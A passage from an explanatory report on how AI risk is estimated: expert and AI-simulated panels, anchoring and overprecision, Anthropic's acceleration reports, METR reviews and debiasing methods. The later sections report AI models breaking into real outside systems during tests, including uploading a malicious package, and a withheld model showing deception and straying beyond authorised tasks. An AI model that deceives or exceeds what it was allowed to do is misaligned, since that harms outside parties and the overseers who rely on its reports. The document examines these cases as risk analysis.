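| The expert's own earlier answers | Later answers that are too similar | Only in extreme cases, such as five identical answers |
| Other experts' first estimates | Convergence on the group's view | Partly, by comparing the two rounds |
| A confidence scale from 50% to 100% | Stated confidence that depends on the limits of the scale | No, because everyone used the same scale |

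In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) analysed the experts' answers and found that a measure of the spread within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds. This convergence could be due to anchoring, but it could also be the result of hearing good arguments, which is the purpose of the discussion.

To measure how strongly the baselines anchored estimates, the researchers would have needed to show two groups different baselines, as in an ordinary anchoring experiment. Their closest test was of the process by which outside experts review the baselines. They gave one reviewer a list of 12 probabilities and warned him that some might be false. They had falsified three, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned.

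The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because no second reviewer saw the original estimates for comparison. For running malicious code, the original estimate was 50% and the false one 85%. The reviewer thought 85% a little high and suggested 60%. If a second reviewer had seen the original 50% and left it unchanged, the anchoring index would be (60 − 50) ÷ (85 − 50), or about 0.29. If the second reviewer had also suggested 60%, the index would be zero. The warning also made this reviewer more suspicious than most would be. In the companion paper, the researchers list anchoring as a risk of asking experts to review a finished model, and suggest having several experts build their own models from scratch.

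### Asking 272 experts about catastrophe

A much larger panel judged AI risks without a model to break them into steps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The survey covered 24 types of risk, but the experts mostly rated only those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

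| Type of risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and they didn't ask the experts for a combined probability. But the experts therefore never had to consider what their separate estimates implied together, and some might have lowered them if they had.

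These figures are high partly because of how catastrophe was defined. A harm counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. According to the cyber study, estimated damage from cybercrime already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI-assisted crime wave could therefore qualify as a catastrophe without killing anyone.

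Other panels answered different questions:

| Panel | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournaments, as cited by Saeri and colleagues | Far larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 0.3% |
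| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) |

The Delphi figure is at least 60 times as high as the tournament figures for 2030, but they don't necessarily conflict, because an event that kills 800 million people is much less likely than one that costs $100 billion. The biosecurity experts' estimate was far smaller than the Delphi figure even though their threshold for deaths was a tenth of the Delphi study's, but it covered only a single year and one kind of disaster. These comparisons can't show which panel is better calibrated.

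Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about their own panel. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each person rated the fields they specialised in, where they may have been most worried. The experts had no record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Small changes in how the survey described a catastrophe could also have moved some risks above or below 10%.

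The format could have raised the estimates too. Someone with no idea how bad a harm will be might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest averages in the study. The experts clearly weren't all doing this, since their answers differed between risks and fell when they assumed precautions. But a tendency to spread points evenly would still inflate any small probability, and measuring its strength would require a survey with a different number of levels.

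The averages also hide disagreement. If 80 experts out of 100 put the chance at 5% and the other 20 put it at 80%, the average is 20%, which none of them estimated. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Their 95% interval for the average on dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range within which the true risk lies.

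The researchers kept their description of "practical" precautions short to avoid anchoring experts on a specific figure, such as a share of national income. As a result, different experts probably imagined different precautions. In later rounds, however, the survey form already contained each person's previous answers, and participants also saw charts of everyone else's. Leaving an answer unchanged took no effort, so stable answers are weak evidence of settled views.

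### AI systems as substitute experts

Experts who understand both AI and cybercrime are scarce, and one risk model can take each of them up to a month of part-time work. The cyber study therefore used human estimates of AI's effect for only one of its nine models. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. They told it, "Historically you have been overconfident," and asked it to compare its estimate with the baseline and consider whether the difference was reasonable. This comparison could reduce implausible estimates but also anchor its estimates more strongly to the baseline.

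On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other and gave narrower ranges, and in two models this overprecision helped produce a strange result. The estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to AI. The simulated experts had partly reasoned that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But they had also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. The study calculates the average of a quantity as

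average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely. The average, which counts the most likely value four times, is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6, or 13.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI will raise the most likely value to 11, but gives a range of only 8 to 14, produces an average of 11. The estimated risk falls even though the expert's best guess is higher than the baseline's. Most discussions of overprecision concern decision-makers who overlook the dangerous end of a range, but here the narrow range also lowered the central estimate.

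Lorenz and Fritz tested AI panels on questions with known answers. Five simulated experts saw how most AI agents had scored on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the score of an agent whose result was hidden. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels lost most of their accuracy when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so they had been using knowledge about particular systems.

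The panels' ranges were much worse than their best guesses. Across the models and benchmarks tested, the true score fell inside the stated range in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. The simulated experts gave "plausible" ranges, so there is no exact hit rate they should have reached. But a plausible range that misses the true score more than half the time is too narrow for most purposes.

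Adding more simulated experts does little to solve this. Lorenz and Fritz found that different characters played by the same AI model differed by 2.4 points per question, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the characters saw a summary of each other's views, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Agreement among five simulated specialists may therefore only show that the same model produced all five answers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round, before the characters see the summary, and from differences between models.

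Lorenz and Fritz also found what looks like anchoring. The information sheet for the ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Their estimates for attackers with AI ended up below the $550,000 average given for attackers without it. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

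Misreading the question is a simpler explanation than anchoring, and people could have misread it too. $165,000 is 3.3 times lower than $550,000. If the human expert who went three times below the baseline was estimating the ransom, the expert may have given a sensible answer to a different question.

AI panels do have one advantage for studying anchoring, because they can start again with no memory of an earlier answer. Researchers could give the same panel a baseline of 25% in one run and 50% in the next, then calculate its anchoring index for every factor in a risk model. This would be impractical with nine busy specialists. However, the AI panel's index couldn't be assumed to hold for people.

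### Does agreement with experts show accuracy?

Supporters of AI panels often cite their agreement with human experts. Lorenz and Fritz, one of whom also worked on the cyber study, treat this agreement as supporting evidence, not proof. An earlier SaferAI study supports their caution. Two panels of human experts estimated the chance that attackers with an AI model would succeed in developing malware, after being told that the chance without AI was 25%. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of the first human panel, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the second. Nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

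Shared baselines also make it easier for AI and human estimates to agree. If human experts raise a 70% baseline to 75%, an AI system that only copies the baseline will be within 5 percentage points of them. A fair test would measure whether the AI panel comes closer to the experts than the unchanged baseline does, just as Lorenz and Fritz compared their benchmark predictions with simple averages.

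An AI panel that agreed perfectly with human experts would reproduce their mistakes. If one had matched the forecasters before Active Site's laboratory trial, it would have overestimated the novices' success just as badly. Human and AI panels probably also share errors because language models learn from what experts write. Agreement between them is therefore weaker support for an answer than agreement between two groups that used separate evidence.

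### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because no validated method exists for making them. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physical theory and observations. For extinction caused by AI, there are no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so the estimates rest only on personal judgement.

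Forecasters usually reply that declining to give a number doesn't remove the judgement. When a government ignores a risk or restricts a technology, it is already acting on a view of how large the risk is. Stating a probability at least lets other people question it. Murray and colleagues defend their cyber estimates similarly, arguing that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Forecasters can also point to superforecasters' success on questions that have been settled.

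Forecasters' tournament records are less relevant to extinction risk than they may seem. Tournaments often score a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and a forecaster says 1 in 100, the exaggeration adds an average of about 0.0001 to the forecaster's penalty. Over 1,000 such questions it would add about 0.1, less than the 0.25 added by answering "50%" to a single yes-or-no question. A forecaster could therefore overstate every rare danger a hundredfold and still have an excellent score. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on settled questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

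The reply justifies writing probabilities down, because an explicit estimate is easier to criticise than a vague one. But it doesn't address the objection that nobody has validated these probabilities. The public's estimates of extinction risk varied enormously with how researchers asked the question, and no outcome can show which answers were more accurate. Experts' estimates may be more consistent, but they could still be wrong.

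Estimates for ransomware are easier to defend because some of them can be tested. One of SaferAI's models predicts that criminal groups will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, which steal and encrypt data, once AI can solve every task in a benchmark of real software flaws. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, the experts' estimates or the model's structure will need revising, although defences and AI capabilities will have changed in the meantime. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

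## Published assessments by AI developers

AI developers can't postpone every release until someone has validated a way of estimating risk, so they make a judgement and sometimes publish it. In a few cases from 2025 and 2026, the judgement can be compared with an outside review, an experiment or a later event.

### Twice as fast, or not quite

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that accelerates the company's research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor.) Faster research leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against model theft and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time it reaches the threshold.

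Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rated the risk from automated research as low. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by rud.is, points out that set tasks could no longer settle the question because the newest models had reached the top of the scale on the company's best tasks.

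The evaluator METR read a private version of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated the overall acceleration. The private version put the speed-up just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

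An estimate that close to a threshold leaves much doubt about which side the true value is on. If errors in the estimate follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of about 20%, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 47% chance that the true factor is above two. If the figure was too high, as Anthropic suspected, and the best estimate was really 1.7, the chance would still be 21%. Few readers would guess this from "not yet". The people who wrote the private version had acknowledged their doubt, so the public wording isn't good evidence that they were overprecise. It left out uncertainty that they knew about, much as the summary of the Reactor Safety Study had done.

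METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Treating the 95% interval as the whole uncertainty is therefore overprecise.

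New data explains some of the difference between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR took into account, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from released models alone could be read as a single jump when Mythos arrived, but that the later models made a lasting change look more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks that Mythos's unusually large training run caused a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that, on Ord's reading, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast.

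The two estimates also use different baselines. The August statement compared research with AI to research without it, whereas METR compared recent progress with past progress. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in October. If the pace of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. By that measure, "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been true even in October. But researchers also had some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI would give a somewhat higher figure.

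Commercial incentives may help explain Anthropic's reassuring public wording, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and crossing the threshold brings costly obligations, but the evidence is circumstantial. Incentives are a weaker explanation for its private estimate, because people outside the company had underestimated the acceleration too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic's private estimate was closer to METR's eventual figure than Greenblatt's was.

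On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A company that can meet a threshold through expectations can act before the danger arrives, but its decision then depends on a forecast. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI capabilities in recent years, so a company that waited for clear observations would probably have acted later. The filing is weak evidence about whether the August judgement was biased, because Anthropic had three more months of results by then.

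### How staff judge their own speed

Anthropic's earlier February report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI models. In a May review, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on other evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

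For the autumn assessment, METR interviewed about 15 of the company's key staff and looked at informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. In October, staff reported that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even if staff judged their own work perfectly, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If a share p of the work needed to produce a better model becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same,

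overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work but not the rest, such as waiting for training runs. A twelvefold gain on the 55% gives an overall speed-up of 2.0, while a sixfold gain gives 1.8. Doubling the poll answer from six to twelve therefore raises the implied overall pace by only about a tenth. A poll result of 12 is compatible with METR's estimate of two, but also with much higher or lower figures, depending on the share of work that AI speeds up.

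Output figures also require care. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July post, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, this implied that each researcher's total output had at least doubled. Others at METR disagreed.

| Figure | Size | What it describes |
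|---|---|---|
| Staff polls, October | about 12 | Staff members' own productivity |
| Kwa's calculation | more than 2 | A researcher's total output, from coding agents alone |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks |
| Benchmark index | 1.9 | Growth in test scores since October 2025 |
| Ord's reading of the same index | 1.4 | The same, allowing for one large training run |

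METR had reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed because of a randomised experiment it ran in 2025. The participants were 16 experienced software developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly chose on which tasks the developer could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

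The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, a Japanese article about the experiment, reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and that the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. If these are percentages of working time, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes by their forecast, 119 in reality, and about 80 by their later estimate. After the experiment, they had lowered their estimate of the speedup by 4 percentage points, when an accurate correction would have been 43.

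The developers in METR's experiment overestimated how much AI increased their speed. The experiment did not measure overprecision, because their estimates had no ranges. Their estimates changed little between the forecast and the later recollection, which looks like anchoring on an earlier guess, but METR did not vary the first guess, so the experiment can't show that it influenced the second. The developers may also have had too little information, since each did a given task only once, with or without AI, and could not see how long it would have taken the other way. Nate Rush, who worked on the study, told IBM that the study did not adequately explain the gap. One participant, Quentin Anthony, suggested that pressing a button that might solve everything at once is more enjoyable than the alternative, and this could make slow work feel fast.

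The measured slowdown is now out of date, but METR had trouble producing a newer estimate. METR (2026) explained in February that many developers had refused to join a new experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. Suppose AI cuts working time by half for one group of developers and by a tenth for an equally large group. The average saving is 30%, but if the first group stays away, the experiment would show only 10%. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thought AI probably sped developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data only very weak evidence of how much. Like Tversky and Griffin's students, some readers focused on the size of the result and neglected how weak the evidence was, concluding that productivity had risen by 18%. Bowley (2026) corrects this reading in *METR's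 developer productivity research*.

Learning about the 2025 experiment may change people's answers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and tripled their speed. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects these staff had the 2025 result in mind. They may have corrected a real bias or relied too heavily on a result about older tools. The survey can't show which, because it did not measure anyone's output.

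### Tests that weren't isolated

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The tests were meant to measure the models' capabilities without putting anyone at risk, but their safety depended on a false assumption about the test environment.

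The estimated risk of a break-in can depend heavily on the assumption that the test environment is sealed. Suppose that in half of all test runs, a model will attack any system it can reach. If testers are certain that the environment is sealed, they will put the chance of a real break-in at zero. If they allow a 2% chance that the seal is faulty, the chance for any one run is 1%. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one break-in is 63% if faults occur independently in each run. If all the runs share one configuration, the chance is only about 2%, but a fault would probably lead to dozens of break-ins. Several incidents in one set of tests may therefore reflect a single mistake.

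Anthropic did not publish a probability that its test environments were isolated, so nobody can say how overprecise the testers were. They may never have considered the question. Misconfigured networks are a familiar problem, so the danger was foreseeable. The error resembles the one in the car-repair experiment, where even mechanics underestimated causes that the fault tree left out. Testers can get the data they need by checking whether a machine can reach the internet, which makes this error more avoidable than a wrong estimate of a catastrophe's probability.

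Anthropic also found that its classifiers, automated filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons, had not been running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in the August report, it also revised an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the new rating was still no higher than "low", according to rud.is.

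A gap of this kind can make an accurate test misleading. If a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, 5% get through. If it doesn't run on a tenth of the traffic, it blocks only 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, and 14.5% get through. More thorough testing would measure more precisely how well the filter works when it runs, but would not reveal the gap, which lets through more dangerous requests than the filter's errors do. How much harm the actual gap could have caused depends on who the contractors were and what they asked for, so the number of chats alone is a poor measure of the danger.

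### Decisions that favoured caution

Developers sometimes hold back a model at their own expense. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model did not meet OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

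OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns, because a delay costs money and helps competitors. It is much weaker evidence that the company's risk assessment was well calibrated. Outsiders will not see how the model would have behaved with millions of users, so they can't tell whether OpenAI judged the danger correctly or exaggerated it. The company may also have had less room for biased judgement than usual. If it set its standards before seeing the results, staff only had to compare the two, although someone still had to choose the standards.

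Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of whether a developer was too alarmed, because outsiders later examined its abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Alarm spread and then faded. *The Drill*, a blog post by aninformedcitizen that is apparently about Mythos, reports that by mid-May security professionals were calling the panic unsupported and Reuters had described the early alarm as overstated.

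Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic was therefore right that there had been a leap, but the evidence supported some fears about it better than others.

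If the earlier trend had continued, an ordinary model would have reached the same level of exploitation seven months later, by about November 2026. The restriction gave defenders a head start on a danger that was coming anyway. It would have been worthwhile even if the model turned out somewhat less dangerous than Anthropic feared, provided the delay did little harm. A company can reasonably guard against an outcome it thinks unlikely, so a cautious decision doesn't imply that it overestimated the probability.

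On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The release alone can't show whether the company had become less worried or was equally worried but more confident in its safeguards. The break-ins disclosed that summer confirmed that such models could get into real systems, but didn't show how much more dangerous they were than earlier models.

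### Problems with scoring the judgements

Companies often state their conclusions in words, which cannot be scored the way percentages can. One part of Anthropic's August report argues that severe misalignment (a model having harmful aims) is "very unlikely" to be both widespread in a model's behaviour and unknown to the company. It supports this with four narrower claims based on different evidence. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

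How far the four claims strengthen each other depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and the odds were even before anyone saw the evidence. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

(15 ÷ 85)² × (30 ÷ 70)² ≈ 0.006

The probability is then about 0.6%. If all four claims rest on the same assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way when it detects a test, they may not justify a probability below 15%. Readers could reasonably call either figure "very unlikely", although the second is about 26 times the first.

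Redactions also make the outside reviews hard to check. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR disclosed where the redactions affected its conclusions, but readers still have to trust its judgement about the missing evidence.

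Reviewers' access has varied widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For an earlier evaluation of GPT-5, METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), these answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. A reviewer who depends on a developer's answers may repeat the developer's mistakes, even if both are honest.

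The cases are also a poor sample of the industry. Most involve Anthropic, partly because it has published long risk reports and invited outsiders to criticise them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing much more than it had to, including some alarming mistakes. A developer that published nothing would look better in a count of known failures than one that reported every problem.

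The acceleration looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written earlier in 2026, Todd was still asking whether progress had sped up. Revenue growth, for example, was ambiguous evidence. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate would rise as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company grew any faster.

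No one knows what an unbiased assessor would have concluded from the evidence Anthropic had in August. If that assessor had put the chance of exceeding a factor of two at 40%, "not yet" would have been the better guess even if it later proved wrong. Measuring the bias would require several teams to judge the same private evidence on the same date without seeing the company's estimate. METR could not be one of those teams, because it had read Anthropic's private figure of just under two before it settled on about two itself. METR also had a great deal of independent evidence for its answer, so the two figures might have agreed without any anchoring.

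## What has been shown to reduce the biases

METR could have removed one source of doubt by writing down its own estimate before it read Anthropic's. Precautions like this take little effort, but researchers have tested them mainly on quizzes, sports results, wildlife counts and the weather, where people can check the answers. How much they would help with AI risk depends largely on whether they work without known outcomes.

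### Looking for reasons to be wrong

When people judge how sure they are of an answer, they rely mostly on evidence in its favour. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested whether writing down contrary evidence would help. In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They then answered ten more after writing down every reason they could think of for and against each option. The exercise made them much better calibrated, although they remained somewhat overconfident about answers they called at least 90% likely to be right.

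Another experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason improves calibration. After choosing an answer, some people wrote a reason it might be right, some wrote a reason it might be wrong, and some wrote one of each. Only those who wrote just a contrary reason became significantly better calibrated. Supporting reasons had no effect, presumably because people think of them anyway. People who wrote both often gave a contrary reason that merely qualified the supporting one. Contrary reasons are also hard to give, since 11 of the 66 people asked for them wrote mostly supporting ones.

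The improvement was modest. The calibration score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers, fell from about 0.015 without reasons to about 0.011 with them. The typical gap therefore shrank from about 12 percentage points to between 10 and 11. These figures cover all three groups, including the one that didn't improve, so contrary reasons alone probably had a larger effect.

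Assessors can do this exercise for an event that has never happened. A team that considers a model safe could list ways its tests might have missed a danger, and a team that expects a disaster could list what might prevent it. But without outcomes, nobody can check whether their doubts have grown by the right amount. If a team correctly puts a risk at 1 in 10,000, spending an hour imagining how it could happen may make their estimate worse.

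### Asking for a range in four steps

The experts in the cyber risk study answered in the four-step format, giving a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence in the range. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues tested this format in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 experts, who estimated rates of infectious disease or numbers of marine invertebrates (*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, 2010). On average, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. By the bell-curve formula, the ranges were about 78% as wide as they should have been, much better than in most earlier studies.

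Speirs-Bridge and colleagues also compared the four-step format with a three-step version that leaves out the confidence question. The four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to the three-step version, but the 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be tiny.

Because experts choose their own confidence level, analysts must convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 and they are 60% confident in a range of 10 to 30. Analysts commonly stretch each side by a factor of 80/60, which gives an "80%" range of about 7 to 33. If the expert's uncertainty is normally distributed, the stretched range covers only 74% of the distribution. The conversion can therefore make experts look more overprecise than they are.

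In three later online experiments, asking for the range before the best guess rather than after it had no significant effect on how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the truth. Asking for the range first is meant to stop people from anchoring on their guess. Participants' 80% ranges contained the truth only 62% to 67% of the time. Block and Harper had earlier found that writing down a best guess first improved calibration.

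Considering the two ends separately seems to help more. In one comparison, 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once and 57% when they estimated each end separately. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that avoids direct estimates. People make a series of choices, and the tool builds a range from the values their choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods of direct estimation and produced more accurate best guesses.

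Asking people to divide probability among bins covering every possible outcome can widen their ranges without making them less sure. In earlier studies, the ranges calculated from people's answers were wider and contained the truth more often, but Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people put some probability in every bin just because the form seemed to require it. In ten experiments, participants predicted the results of sports games or other people's preferences, and the researchers measured everyone's confidence in the same way, whether or not they had filled in the bins. Filling them in usually made people more confident, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed.

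In one of these experiments, participants could also bet on their predictions. Those who said they were more confident were more willing to bet (a correlation of about 0.28), but the width of their ranges was almost unrelated to betting. Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI risks used a similar format, with five levels of harm as the bins, so the format may not have made the experts any more doubtful.

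If the nine experts in the cyber risk study were as overprecise as the epidemiologists and ecologists, their ranges were about a fifth too narrow. The four-step format can be used without outcome data, but it offers little protection against an outcome nobody has listed, because experts can only name the highest value they can imagine.

### Practice with feedback

In calibration training, people answer a batch of questions, see how often they were right at each level of confidence, and repeat the process. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran 11 sessions of 200 questions each. Koriat and colleagues report that almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. People had probably learned a simple adjustment, such as saying 80% where they would have said 90%. But their improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, even when the answer format was the same. Assessors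 who practise on general knowledge might therefore be no better calibrated about AI.

Weather forecasters get feedback on the quantities they forecast. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, had two experienced forecasters in Denver give 50% and 75% ranges for 132 daily high and low temperatures. The ranges contained the actual temperature 45.5% and 73.5% of the time. The 50% ranges were also informative, averaging 6.2°F wide, compared with 14.8°F for ranges based only on the previous five years' records. Murphy and Winkler later concluded, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), that forecasters could also give reliable probabilities of rain.

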